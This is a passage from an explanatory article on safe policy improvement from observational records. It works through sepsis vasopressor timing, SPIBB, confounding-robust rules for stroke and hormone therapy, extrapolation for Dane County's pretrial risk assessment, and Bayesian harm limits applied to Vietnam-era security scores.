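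This evidence is better than the AI Clinician's in that far more patients can match the rule, because starting a single drug is a much simpler decision than choosing repeatedly among 25 treatments. But the study compares patients whose treatment happened to match the model's recommendation with patients whose treatment did not, and it adjusts only for what the hospitals recorded. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* argues that the severity of the shock affects outcomes more than any time cutoff does. If the recorded measurements capture severity imperfectly, some of the apparent benefit of good timing could come from treating less severe cases.

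The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, another review of the study, notes that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin found no significant reduction in deaths. Those trials did not test this model's timing, so they don't refute it. CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* quotes Natalie Achamallah, a critical care specialist, as saying the study does not show that the model makes these decisions better than clinicians. The researchers plan to use the model in real clinical settings, according to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*.

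### Keeping to the baseline where records are thin

The AI Clinician learned a complete new rule first and then tried to evaluate it. In 2019, Romain Laroche and colleagues proposed a method that limits what the algorithm can change in the first place. They called it safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping, or SPIBB. ("Bootstrapping" here means falling back on the baseline and has nothing to do with resampling.)

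The analyst sets a minimum count, $N_{\min}$. If the records contain a combination of state and treatment fewer than $N_{\min}$ times, the new rule must use that treatment exactly as often as the baseline does. All the remaining probability in that state goes to the treatment with the highest estimated value among those with enough records. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write this step in essentially the following form, where $N(s,a)$ is the count and $\pi_0$ the baseline:

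$$\pi'(a\mid s)=\begin{cases}\pi_0(a\mid s) & \text{if } N(s,a)<N_{\min},\\[4pt] \displaystyle\sum_{a':\,N(s,a')\ge N_{\min}}\pi_0(a'\mid s) & \text{if } a \text{ has the highest } Q \text{ of the others},\\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This invented example has two states, three vasopressor doses and a minimum count of 50. The estimated survival assumes the patient gets the given dose now and the baseline treatment afterwards.

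| State | Dose | Times recorded | Baseline probability | Estimated survival | Unrestricted rule | SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shock | None | 10 | 5% | 90% | 100% | 5% |
| Shock | Low | 80 | 40% | 60% | 0 | 95% |
| Shock | High | 110 | 55% | 55% | 0 | 0 |
| Stable | None | 600 | 60% | 92% | 0 | 98% |
| Stable | Low | 380 | 38% | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Stable | High | 20 | 2% | 95% | 100% | 2% |

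Nine of the ten untreated patients in shock survived, so the unrestricted rule would stop treating shock. SPIBB keeps the untreated share at 5% and moves everyone else to the low dose. Its estimated survival in the shock state is 61.5%, compared with 58.8% for the baseline.

Now suppose the ten untreated patients were lucky and the true survival rate without treatment is 30%. The unrestricted rule would lower survival in shock from 55.8% to 30%. SPIBB would still raise it by 2.75 points, because it leaves as many patients untreated as the baseline does, so the error affects both equally. After updating the rule, the algorithm recalculates the values under the new rule and repeats the process, since better treatment of stable patients also makes it more valuable to get a patient out of shock.

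The AI Clinician had a similar safeguard that barred options with fewer than five observed transitions, whereas SPIBB chooses rare options as often as the doctors did.

### What the guarantee costs in records

SPIBB comes with a weaker promise than the definition of safe policy improvement used for the clinic:

$$\Pr\bigl(V(\hat\pi)\ge V(\pi_0)-\zeta\bigr)\ge 1-\delta$$

The slack term $\zeta$ is a permitted loss, so the new rule can be slightly worse than the baseline without breaking the guarantee. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, give a minimum count that is always large enough:

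$$N_{\min}=\frac{32\,V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\ln\frac{8|S|^2|A|^2}{\delta}$$

Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and treatments, and $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value. (The paper prints $\zeta$ without the square, which must be a slip, because the count would then depend on the units of the outcome.)

The AI Clinician uses 750 states and 25 treatments, with $V_{\max}$ equal to 100 and $\gamma$ equal to 0.99. For an error level of 5% and a slack of 5 points, equivalent to 2.5 extra deaths per hundred patients before discounting, the formula requires about 3.2 billion records of each combination of state and treatment. The Boston data contain about 250,000 steps, an average of 13 per combination.

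Part of the problem is that the formula allows for sequences that go on indefinitely, while these records have at most 18 steps. As a rough adjustment, replacing the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100, with 18 would still require about 100 million records per combination. Galesloot and colleagues call the data requirement for a tight guarantee "prohibitively large".

In practice, analysts usually pick a minimum count that seems reasonable and calculate the slack from it. With a minimum of 50, the formula gives the AI Clinician a slack of about 40,000 points on a scale that runs from −100 to 100. A slack that large makes the guarantee uninformative, although the two-state example suggests that SPIBB may still be a sensible precaution at that setting.

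Engelen and colleagues reduce the amount of data required by using known structure. For example, a machine part might have the same probability of failing in 20 different situations. With ten records each, no situation reaches a minimum count of 100, but together they have 200. The analyst has to know that the probabilities are equal but doesn't need to know their value.

They also remove some options before looking at any data. For each option, they work out the best and worst results possible, assuming every chance event goes well or every one goes badly. If one option's best result is worse than another's worst, the first option cannot be part of an optimal rule. On standard test problems and a new one based on rock-paper-scissors, these techniques reduced the data needed by several orders of magnitude while keeping the same guarantee.

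Doing the same for sepsis would be hard. An engineer may know that two failures have the same cause, but nobody knows that two groups of patients respond to a drug with exactly the same probabilities. If an analyst assumed that they did and was wrong, the guarantee would be false even though the pooled counts were large.

Another weakness of SPIBB is that it treats the baseline as safe. Galesloot and colleagues' method adds a "shield" that bans treatments too likely to lead to a state the user has marked as unsafe. It puts an interval around each transition probability and assumes the worst case within those intervals. On four test problems, shielding mostly improved both average and worst-case results, especially when data were scarce. The user has to know which transitions are possible, and the intervals are wide when counts are low. With 13 records, a 95% interval for a single transition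 extends about 38 percentage points either side of the estimate, and the method needs even wider intervals because they must all hold at once.

All of these methods count records, and, as with the clinic's sturdy patients, no number of records removes hidden confounding.

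## Stroke treatment: guarantees when some causes are unrecorded

More records do not reduce hidden confounding, so a narrow confidence interval can be centered on the wrong value. In this invented example, 6,000 stroke patients look identical in a hospital's records. Half had severe strokes, but doctors did not record the severity, though they could see it. They gave a drug to two thirds of the severe cases and one third of the mild ones.

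| Patients | Given the drug | Of these, recovered | Not given the drug | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2,000 | 800 (40%) | 1,000 | 300 (30%) |
| Mild | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 2,000 | 1,600 (80%) |
| All, as recorded | 3,000 | 1,700 (57%) | 3,000 | 1,900 (63%) |

The drug raises the chance of recovery by 10 percentage points in both groups. But an analyst who sees only the last row will estimate that it lowers recovery by 6.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.2 to 9.1. With 600,000 such patients, the interval would narrow to between 6.4 and 6.9 points, even further from the true effect.

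Suppose the baseline is a guideline to give everyone the drug. Withdrawing the drug would pass a one-sided 5% test in nearly every sample of 6,000 patients, so the false adoption rate would be close to 100%.

### Limiting how far the doctors could have departed from the records

In *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) look for rules that beat the baseline despite a limited amount of hidden confounding. They set the limit with the marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan proposed in 2006. Let $e(x)$ be the recorded propensity for patients with characteristics $x$, and let $e(x,u)$ be the true propensity once the unrecorded factor $u$ is included. The model assumes that

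$$\frac1\Gamma\le\frac{e(x,u)/(1-e(x,u))}{e(x)/(1-e(x))}\le\Gamma.$$

The sensitivity parameter Γ limits how many times higher or lower the true odds of treatment can be than the odds based on recorded factors. Γ = 1 means no hidden confounding, and an infinite Γ allows any amount. The model does not restrict how strongly the unrecorded factor affects recovery.

In the example, the recorded propensity is 0.5, so the odds are 1. With Γ = 2, the true odds lie between 1/2 and 2, and the true propensity lies between 1/3 and 2/3, a range just wide enough to include the doctors' actual treatment probabilities. A treated patient's weight in the IPW estimate, ordinarily 2, can then be anything from 1.5 to 3. In general, a recorded weight $w$ becomes a range from $1+(w-1)/\Gamma$ to $1+\Gamma(w-1)$. Rare treatments have wider ranges. For example, a recorded weight of 10 could be anything from 5.5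 to 19.

If the analyst knew who had a severe stroke, the right weights would be 1.5 for treated severe patients and 3 for treated mild ones. IPW would then correctly estimate that 65% of patients would recover if everyone got the drug. Since nobody can tell from the records which patients need which weight, the method considers every combination within the ranges and chooses

$$\hat\pi\in\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\min_{W}\;\sum_a\frac{\sum_{i:A_i=a}W_i\,\bigl(\pi(a\mid X_i)-\pi_0(a\mid X_i)\bigr)\,Y_i}{\sum_{i:A_i=a}W_i}.$$

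The sum is the estimated improvement over the baseline $\pi_0$, so the method picks the rule with the largest worst-case improvement. Kallus and Zhou count outcomes as losses and describe this as minimising worst-case regret against the baseline, which differs from regret against the best available rule. Dividing by the total weight prevents the worst case from being reached just by raising or lowering all the weights together, which would give no information about which patients did better.

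The algorithm alternates between two steps. First, it finds the weights most damaging to the current rule. To do this, it sorts patients by how much they count for or against the rule, finds a cutoff, and gives those on the "against" side their largest possible weight and the others their smallest. Then it adjusts the rule slightly to do better under those weights.

### Why the baseline sets a floor

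If the baseline is one of the permitted rules, its improvement over itself is zero whatever the weights, because $\pi-\pi_0$ is zero for every patient. The chosen rule has the highest worst-case improvement of the permitted rules, so its worst case is at least zero. If Γ is large enough, the true weights are among those considered, so the rule's estimated improvement under them is also at least zero. The chosen rule can then be worse than the baseline only because of sampling error.

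Kallus and Zhou prove that this sampling error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ even when there is hidden confounding, but their bound on it is large. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and true propensities between 1/3 and 2/3, then with 6,000 patients and a 5% error level, the formula in the conference version of the paper allows for at least 24 percentage points of error, plus more for a flexible class of rules. In their experiments, they choose the rule with the best worst case without requiring it to clear this margin. This protects against confounding but doesn't keep false adoptions below a stated error level.

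### Hiding the worst outcomes in a stroke trial

To test the method on confounded records while still being able to check the results against the truth, Kallus and Zhou deliberately introduced confounding into part of the data from the International Stroke Trial, which had randomised patients to aspirin, the blood thinner heparin, both or neither. They used 7,233 patients, a third of whom had received aspirin with high-dose heparin and the rest aspirin alone. The outcome was a score combining death, another stroke, side effects and recovery at six months. On average, adding heparin made this score significantly worse. The baseline was to give everyone aspirin alone.

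They set aside some patients as an unaltered test set. They drew training records from the rest, with older patients more likely to be included, and then removed the 10% of heparin patients with the worst outcomes and the 10% of aspirin-only patients with the best. The remaining records made heparin look better than it was. They repeated this ten times, with about 2,430 training patients each time.

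| Γ | What the robust rule did |
|---|---|
| Close to 1 | Performed much like ordinary IPW, which ignores hidden confounding |
| About 1.35 to 1.65 | Considered heparin for between 1% and 20% of patients, increasingly those with a high predicted risk of death |
| Above about 2.5 | Gave almost everyone aspirin alone |

The robust rule improved on the baseline only once Γ rose above its lowest values, whereas ordinary learning from the biased records risked giving heparin to people it would harm. At the highest values of Γ, the apparent gain came from only five or six patients, so it is weak evidence of improvement.

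Kallus and Zhou conclude that the rule gave heparin to the patients who would benefit. The systematic review they cite supports only the weaker claim that heparin might help the highest-risk patients, for whom there is little trial evidence. Their theorem also doesn't cover this experiment. The training records contain nobody who took heparin and had one of the worst outcomes, so for patients who would have had such an outcome on heparin, the true propensity is zero, which no finite Γ allows. The robust rule's improvement is encouraging partly because the confounding was more extreme than the method assumes, but it is an empirical result that the theorem did not guarantee.

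### Hormone therapy and real confounding

The extended version of the paper replaces the stroke trial with a case in which the confounding occurred naturally. The Women's Health Initiative in the United States studied hormone replacement therapy both in a randomised trial and in records of women who had chosen whether to take it. In the records, women on the therapy had 40–50% less coronary heart disease. In the trial, heart disease rose so much among treated women that the researchers stopped that part early. One explanation is that women who chose the therapy also tended to exercise more and eat better.

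Kallus and Zhou learned rules from 48,458 women in the observational study and tested them on 13,594 in the trial. The baseline was no treatment. The outcome was systolic blood pressure minus a hypothetical bonus for treatment, which represented relief from menopausal symptoms. They varied the bonus to see how the methods would perform if the therapy were more or less useful.

| Bonus, in points of blood pressure | Ordinary IPW rule | Robust rule |
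|---|---|---|
| Small | Harmful | Keeps to no treatment |
| About 0.7 to 1.0 | Harmful | Better than no treatment at moderate Γ |
| About 1.0 to 1.5 | Beneficial | Worse than IPW, because it treats too few women |

In the middle range, the robust rule tended to treat younger women, which fits the medical view that the therapy's risks outweigh its benefits at older ages. The last row shows the method's drawback, which is that no treatment is a poor baseline to fall back on when the treatment helps nearly everybody. Confounding may not explain the whole difference, since the women in the trial may have differed from those in the observational study in other ways.

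### Bounding a rule's value or its improvement

Two later papers tighten the worst case by using sharp bounds on a rule's value, which are the narrowest bounds that the records and Γ allow. They are *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) and *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025).

Within each type of patient, the correct weights of those who got a treatment must average to the ordinary weight, because together they represent everyone of that type. In the stroke example, that average is 2. So to find the lowest possible recovery rate with Γ = 2, we give a weight of 3 to the third of these patients with the worst outcomes and 1.5 to the rest. Kallus and Zhou's formula divides by the sum of the weights without requiring this average, so it also allows combinations of weights that could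 not occur.

| Rule | Ordinary estimate of recovery | Sharp bounds, Γ = 2 | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug for everyone | 56.7% | 42.5% to 67.5% | 65% |
| Drug for nobody | 63.3% | 47.5% to 72.5% | 55% |
| Doctors' current practice | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Withdrawing the drug from everyone could lower recovery by at most 67.5 − 47.5 = 20 points under the sharp bounds, and by at most 26 points under Kallus and Zhou's bounds. A bound that overstates the possible harm makes a method keep the baseline more often than necessary.

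Suppose again that the baseline gives everyone the drug. An analyst who maximises worst-case value compares 42.5% with 47.5% and withdraws it, which costs 10 points of recovery. An analyst who maximises worst-case improvement keeps the drug, because withdrawing it might do harm. Jin, Xu and colleagues show that the best rule of the second kind, if any rule is permitted, is

$$\pi(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \tau^-(x)\ge 0,\\ \pi_0(x) & \text{if } \tau^-(x)<0<\tau^+(x),\\ 0 & \text{if } \tau^+(x)\le 0,\end{cases}$$

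where $\tau^-(x)$ and $\tau^+(x)$ are the sharp lower and upper bounds on the treatment's effect for people of type $x$. The rule changes someone's treatment only when every possibility within the limit favours the change. If the baseline had been to give nobody the drug, the same rule would have kept that instead, so it protects a bad baseline as faithfully as a good one.

Hess and colleagues describe maximising worst-case value and maximising worst-case improvement as equivalent, but in the example they lead to opposite decisions. Their bound on improvement takes the worst case for the new rule and, separately, the best case for the baseline. Even if both rules give everyone the drug, the bound allows the new rule to be 25 points worse. A positive result still proves an improvement, but the test is stricter than necessary because it includes uncertainty about people whose treatment would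 not change. The paired comparison for the French job seekers avoided this.

When the baseline is the practice that produced the records, its value can be calculated without weights, because the hospital already knows how many patients recovered. Jin, Xu and colleagues therefore add the option of continuing current practice, shown in the last row of the table. In the example, this option has the highest worst-case value, and an analyst who chose it would avoid the mistake of withdrawing the drug.

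Both papers also give doubly robust estimates of the bounds. In Kallus and Zhou's method, by contrast, errors in the estimated propensities directly affect the result, which makes it harder to use flexible machine-learning models.

Hess and colleagues compared their rule, which maximises worst-case value, with three others on simulated data. The table gives the average improvement over assigning treatment at random.

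| True Γ | Ordinary IPW | Ordinary doubly robust | Kallus and Zhou | Hess and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.30 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

The ordinary methods did best with mild confounding, but the newer method was clearly ahead when confounding was stronger. Some of its lead over Kallus and Zhou's method comes from the difference in aims. Their method returns to the baseline when the evidence is unclear, and a random baseline is a poor fallback. Both robust methods also had the advantage of being given the true Γ.

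### Choosing Γ

The main objection to all of these methods is that analysts cannot learn Γ from the data. The bottom row of the first table fits a harmful drug with no confounding and a helpful drug with Γ = 2 equally well. An analyst can calculate how much confounding would overturn a conclusion. In the example, the records no longer prove that the drug is harmful once Γ exceeds about 1.18, the level at which the true propensities could range from 46% to 54%. But more records of the same kind won't show whether the doctors' choices varied by that much. Kallus and Zhou accept that if an analyst knows nothing about the missing factors, Γ should be infinite and no improvement can be guaranteed.

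One common way to choose Γ is to leave out each recorded characteristic in turn and see how much the estimated odds of treatment change. If leaving out age changes them by a factor of 1.5, a Γ of 1.5 would protect against an unrecorded factor that matters as much as age. For hormone therapy, Kallus and Zhou found that most characteristics changed the odds by a factor of at most about 1.2, but age and a few others mattered more. They assumed that nothing unrecorded was as important as age, so they considered values up to 1.2. They plotted how each rule would fare if the true Γ were higher or lower than the one used to learn it. A rule learned with Γ = 1.14 looked safe up to 1.2, while one learned with 1.05 could do considerable harm.

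Another check uses an outcome that the treatment cannot affect. If treated people still do better on it, Γ must be at least large enough to explain the difference. This check does not give a maximum for Γ.

Jin, Xu and colleagues tried a third approach on the American job training experiment that Kitagawa and Tetenov had used. The experiment randomised who was eligible for training, but about 23% of people did not follow their assignment, so motivation may have influenced who took part. Random eligibility gives separate bounds on the effect of taking part. They chose the smallest Γ that made their lower bounds at least as cautious as these for 80% of applicants. This Γ was 2.5 for bounding improvement and 4.5 for bounding value. Since the same people made the same choices in both cases, these numbers measure how cautious the bounds are, not how strong the confounding was.

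The choice of Γ greatly affected how many people would be trained. At Γ = 1, the method would select nearly everybody for training. At 1.5 and above, the rule based on improvement would select almost nobody, and at 2.5 and above, the rule based on value would select only about 5%. Yet in the randomised comparison, offering training to everyone was estimated to raise average earnings by more than the programme cost.

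Jin, Xu and colleagues also studied Head Start, which serves poor families, using records of 3,826 children. Family income changed the odds the most, so they set Γ to 3.6 on that basis. Without any allowance for confounding, the best simple rule sent no children to Head Start. With Γ = 3.6, it sent about 8%, all from poorer families whose mothers had low test scores, and assigned most other children to no preschool. The researchers point out that this fits the programme's mission, but that is not evidence that the children would learn more. When the rule could also leave the choice to families, it did so for about 96% of children. Jin, Xu and colleagues call the choice of Γ unresolved.

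Trying several values of Γ and keeping the one that performs best does not reveal the true Γ either. Hess and colleagues also biased records from the International Stroke Trial by deleting 60% of the untreated patients with above-average blood pressure and 60% of the aspirin patients with below-average blood pressure, then hiding the blood pressure measurements. If the treatment groups were of equal size, this changed the odds of any treatment by a factor of at most about 3, but their rule performed best with Γ = 24.

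A result can also pass a demanding test for hidden confounding and still be wrong for another reason. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, learned rules for preventing further strokes from the records of 44,894 patients in South Korea. One rule appeared to beat the doctors, with a p-value of 0.0002. Rhee calculated an E-value, which measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be associated with both treatment and outcome to explain a result away. It was 18, which would normally be very reassuring. Rhee then subtracted from each patient's outcome the part that a model could predict from their condition on arrival, and learned a new rule. The estimated gain fell by three quarters and was no longer significant. Subtracting such a prediction does not change how much one rule truly beats another, so a solid gain should mostly have remained. The records included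 the severity of these strokes, but the evaluation had handled it badly, and a test for unrecorded causes could not detect that.

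## Pretrial release recommendations: improving a rule that never varied

The hospital records in the stroke example left out one of the doctors' reasons for giving the drug. When a published formula determines the choice, every reason is on record, so there is no hidden confounding. But the formula leads to the same choice for everyone with the same inputs, so the records never show how those people would have fared under a different choice.

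*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) studies such a formula in Dane County, Wisconsin. After an arrest, a judge there decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no money up front, or to demand cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) informs this decision with two six-level scores, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent crime.

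The flag depends on a simple sum:

| Risk factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Current violent offence, aged over 20 | 2 |
| Current violent offence, aged 20 or under | 3 |
| Another charge pending | 1 |
| Any earlier conviction | 1 |
| One or two earlier violent convictions | 1 |
| Three or more earlier violent convictions | 2 |

Anyone with four points or more gets the flag, and the system then recommends cash bail and the closest supervision. For most other people, it looks up the two six-level scores in a grid and recommends a signature bond if both scores are below 5.

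A 30-year-old arrested for a violent offence, with another charge pending and one earlier conviction for theft, has four points and gets the flag, but would not get it with a cutoff of five. To evaluate that cutoff with IPW, an analyst would need people with four points and no flag. There are none, so the weight would be zero divided by zero. The *Supplemental Appendix to “Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation”* shows that replacing this undefined weight with zero makes IPW choose the existing formula regardless of the data, as long as the utility gained from a good outcome exceeds the utility lost by making a recommendation. AIPW gives the outcome model's predictions without correction.

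The county ran an experiment that randomised only whether the judge saw the PSA. It covered 1,891 first arrests, all handled by one judge, who saw the PSA in 948 of them. The experiment shows how the existing PSA compares with no PSA, but not how another formula would perform.

### Limiting how fast outcomes can change

Ben-Michael and colleagues get around this by assuming that people with similar scores have similar outcomes under the same recommendation. Let $m(a,x)$ be the average outcome of people with score $x$ under recommendation $a$. The simplest version assumes that this average changes by at most $\lambda_a$ for each extra point. The unseen outcomes then have limits:

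$$\max_{x'}\bigl\{m(a,x')-\lambda_a|x-x'|\bigr\}\;\le\; m(a,x)\;\le\;\min_{x'}\bigl\{m(a,x')+\lambda_a|x-x'|\bigr\}$$

Here $x'$ runs over the scores at which the existing formula does recommend $a$. The range widens as $x$ gets further from those scores.

Many outcome functions fit within these limits and agree with the records. If $\mathcal M$ is the set of them, the method chooses

$$\hat\pi\in\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\min_{m\in\mathcal M}\bigl\{V(\pi,m)-V(\pi_0)\bigr\}.$$

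This is the worst-case improvement criterion that Kallus and Zhou used. Unlike in the stroke example, maximising worst-case value would give the same answer, because the value of the existing rule $\pi_0$ is known from the records.

In an invented example, the cutoff for a flag is four points. Among unflagged people, 97% of those with no points commit no new violent crime, and this share falls by one percentage point with each additional point, to 94% at three points. Suppose the share among unflagged people can change by at most 3 percentage points from one score to the next. A flag counts as a loss of 1 unit and a new violent crime as a loss of 20.

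| Points | Observed share without a violent crime, with the flag | Possible share without the flag | Worst-case gain from removing the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95% | 91% to 97% | 1 − 20 × 0.04 = 0.2 |
| 5 | 94% | 88% to 100% | 1 − 20 × 0.06 = −0.2 |
| 6 | 93% | 85% to 100% | 1 − 20 × 0.08 = −0.6 |

The method raises the cutoff to five, because removing the flag at four points produces a gain even in the worst case. Suppose the true share without the flag keeps falling by one percentage point per score, to 93%, 92% and 91%. Removing the flag would gain 0.6 units per person at all three scores. If the scores are equally common, the cautious rule gets only a third of the possible gain. More records would not narrow the ranges, because their width comes from the slope limit.

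Changing either assumption changes the decision. If a violent crime counts as a loss of 10 units, the method removes every flag, and if it counts as a loss of 40, the cutoff stays at four. With the original loss of 20, a slope limit of 1 point removes every flag and a limit of 5 points keeps the cutoff at four.

### The guarantee and its slack

With unlimited data, the chosen rule cannot be worse than the existing one if the existing rule is among the candidates and the slope limit is correct. With limited data, Ben-Michael and colleagues replace the observed averages in the limits with the ends of a confidence band that holds for all scores at once. If the band in the example reached 2 percentage points below each average, the worst case at a score of four would fall from 91% to 89%. Removing the flag at that score could then lose 0.2 units, so the method would keep the existing cutoff.

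Let $\delta_1$ be the chance that the band misses the truth somewhere. With probability at least $1-\delta_1-\delta_2$,

$$V(\hat\pi)\ge V(\pi_0)-6C(K-1)\left[R_n+2\sqrt{\frac{\ln\bigl((K-1)/\delta_2\bigr)}{n}}\right].$$

$K$ is the number of possible recommendations and $C$ is the largest absolute utility. $R_n$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the permitted rules can fit noise. It shrinks as data accumulate if the class of rules is simple.

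Like SPIBB's guarantee for sepsis, this one permits a loss, which is large for Dane County. If a violent crime counts as a loss of seven units and a flag as one, and $\delta_2$ is 5%, the square-root term alone allows the new rule to be 3.3 units worse per case. At most 347 of the 1,891 people had the flag, so removing every flag would reduce the loss by at most 0.18 units per case. The formal guarantee is therefore uninformative here, and any real protection comes from choosing the rule cautiously.

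That caution did help in simulations with 500 to 2,000 people. The method improved on the existing rule on average at every setting tried, even when the assumed slope limit was half the largest jump in the data. Fitting a flexible curve to the observed scores and trusting its predictions elsewhere gave a much worse rule than the existing one. (The curve was a fourth-degree polynomial through five scores, which extrapolates notoriously badly, so this was an easy method to beat.)

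### What changed in Dane County

The real analysis used the cases where the judge had not seen the PSA. At each score, the experiment estimates how much showing the PSA changed the rate of violent crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues put their limits on this effect instead of on the crime rate because effects often vary less from person to person than outcomes do.

They set the slope limits by multiplying the largest jump between neighbouring scores in the data by a safety factor between 1 and 10. The largest jump was 1.6 percentage points for people without the flag and 43.3 points for people with it. They used an 80% confidence band, which had up to a 20% chance of missing the truth, compared with the 5% common elsewhere.

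With a safety factor of 3, the limit for flagged people is 130 points per score, which is so large that it barely restricts what could happen if people with fewer than four points got the flag. The data could therefore support fewer flags but hardly more. The limit is also based on very few people, because it comes from the jump between five and six points, and at most about 17 people had six.

The researchers counted a flag as a loss of 1 and tried values from 1 to 20 for the loss from a violent crime. They didn't choose a single value because they consider that a decision for policymakers and the communities affected. If a violent crime counts as a loss of 7, a flag is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a violent crime by more than 14 percentage points, and at a loss of 20 that threshold falls to 5 points.

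| Part of the system | Result |
|---|---|
| Cutoff for the violence flag | Rises from 4 to at least 6 if a crime costs up to 7 flags, even with a safety factor of 10. With a factor of 3, it stays at 4 if a crime costs 13 or more. |
| Points for the violence flag | Fewer points for violent convictions and a violent current offence at intermediate costs. No change if a crime costs 14 or more. |
| Scores for missing court and new crime | No change |
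| Grid for recommending bail | Changes only when both the cost of a crime and the confidence level are low |

A cutoff of six would remove 95% of the flags. The evidence for this cutoff is that showing the PSA at five points raised the share of cash bail decisions by over 30 percentage points without meaningfully reducing violent crime. At four points, showing the PSA had little effect on cash bail or violent crime.

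The analysis of the points assumes that each risk factor adds a separate amount to the PSA's effect. There is some evidence against this for flagged people (p = 0.067). If the analysis instead allows pairs of factors to interact, the method keeps the existing points whenever a violent crime is judged worse than a flag. Some pairs, such as a violent current offence with three earlier violent convictions, always trigger the flag, so the records contain no unflagged cases with those pairs for comparison.

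The same problem is worse for the two six-level scores. Even without interactions, the data would need to include every level of the score alongside every value of each risk factor. The bail grid has some usable variation in the middle, but only three cases with a new-crime score of 3 received a cash bail recommendation. Ben-Michael and colleagues stress that a lack of strong evidence for a change does not show that the existing system is good.

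The recommendation to flag fewer people depends heavily on how harmful a flag is. The researchers cite a survey in which half of the respondents rated being assaulted as equivalent to between five days and six months in detention. If a flag were as bad as a month in detention, an assault would be at most six times as bad as a flag, and the cutoff should rise. But a flag is only advice to a judge. If it led to a month's detention 30% of the time, an assault would be at most 20 times as bad as a flag, and with a safety factor of 3 the method would keep the existing cutoff. When the researchers instead assigned the harm to the judge's actual bail decision and tried to improve the points, they found no safe change at any confidence level above zero.

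### Limiting harm to groups

Everything so far concerns the average outcome, which can rise while some people do worse. In *Bayesian safe policy learning with chance constrained optimization*, Jia, Ben-Michael and Imai (2025) limit the share of people who belong to groups that a new rule would harm, where a group is everyone with the same recorded characteristics.

They give an example with two equally large groups. One new rule raises the first group's average outcome by 4 and lowers the second's by 2, while another raises both by 1. Both rules improve the overall average by 1, so a limit on average harm treats them alike, even though the first rule harms half of the population and the second harms nobody.

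In practice the effects are uncertain. The method starts from a prior, a probability distribution for the effects before seeing the data, and updates it to a posterior. Let $r_a(x)$ be the posterior probability that recommendation $a$ is worse for group $x$ than the existing one, and let $p(x)$ be the group's share of the population. The method solves

$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\mathbb E\bigl[V(\pi)\mid\text{data}\bigr]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_x p(x)\,r_{\pi(x)}(x)\le\varepsilon.$$

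The sum is the expected share of people in harmed groups. Groups whose recommendation stays the same add nothing to it, so the existing rule always satisfies the limit. The analyst can calculate every $r_a(x)$ before searching for a rule, which makes it practical to combine flexible models with complicated rules. The worst-case method instead has to search over outcome functions and rules together.

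Another of their examples shows how the limit works. Nobody currently gets the treatment. Its effect on group A has a posterior mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 10, while its effect on group B has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.3. The table assumes that the groups are equally large and that the two effects are independent.

| Who gets the treatment | Expected gain | Expected share in harmed groups | Probability that the average falls |
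|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 5.0 | 7.9% | 15.9% |
| Group B | 0.5 | 0.04% | 0.08% |
| Both | 5.5 | 8.0% | 13.6% |

With $\varepsilon$ at 5%, the method treats only group B and loses most of the expected gain. At 10%, it treats both groups. A 10% limit on the probability that the average falls would still allow treating only group B, so a limit on harm to groups can be less strict than a limit on harm to the average.

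The level $\varepsilon$ also means something different from the error level $\delta$. An $\varepsilon$ of 10% could mean that a rule is certain to harm a tenth of the population, or that it has a 10% chance of harming everybody. The basic version counts a tiny loss the same as a large one, though the analyst can choose to count only losses above a certain size. Some people can do worse even when their group benefits on average.

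### Security scores in the Vietnam War

Jia and colleagues applied this method to the Hamlet Evaluation System, which the American military used to rate the security of regions in South Vietnam. In its 1969 version, fixed tables combined 20 measures of military, political and economic conditions into a score from 1 to 5. Regions with low scores had a higher priority for air strikes. As in Dane County, the same inputs always produced the same score.

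The data cover 1,954 regions, of which commanders targeted 1,024 in the last quarter of 1969. The outcomes are ratings of each region's safety, economy and civic life in January 1970. Jia and colleagues first relearned only the last table, which combines a military, a political and a socioeconomic score. They required that a better input never lower the final score. These are the results when the goal was regional safety:

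| Limit on expected share in harmed groups | Regions originally scored 2 | Regions originally scored 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | All rise to 3 | All rise to 4 |
| 10% | 46.5% rise | 94.5% rise |
| 1% | 13.8% rise | 1.4% rise, 3.4% fall |

The learned tables generally rated regions as more secure, which would probably have meant fewer air strikes. They also gave more weight to socioeconomic conditions and less to military ones, even though the goal was safety.

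No region's score changed by more than one point, largely because of the prior. Jia and colleagues modelled the effect of raising a score by one point with Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over curves. They centred the prior for each effect on zero and assumed that effects change smoothly between similar regions. Changing a score by two points would mean extrapolating further from the data, where the estimated benefit shrinks towards zero and the risk of harm grows.

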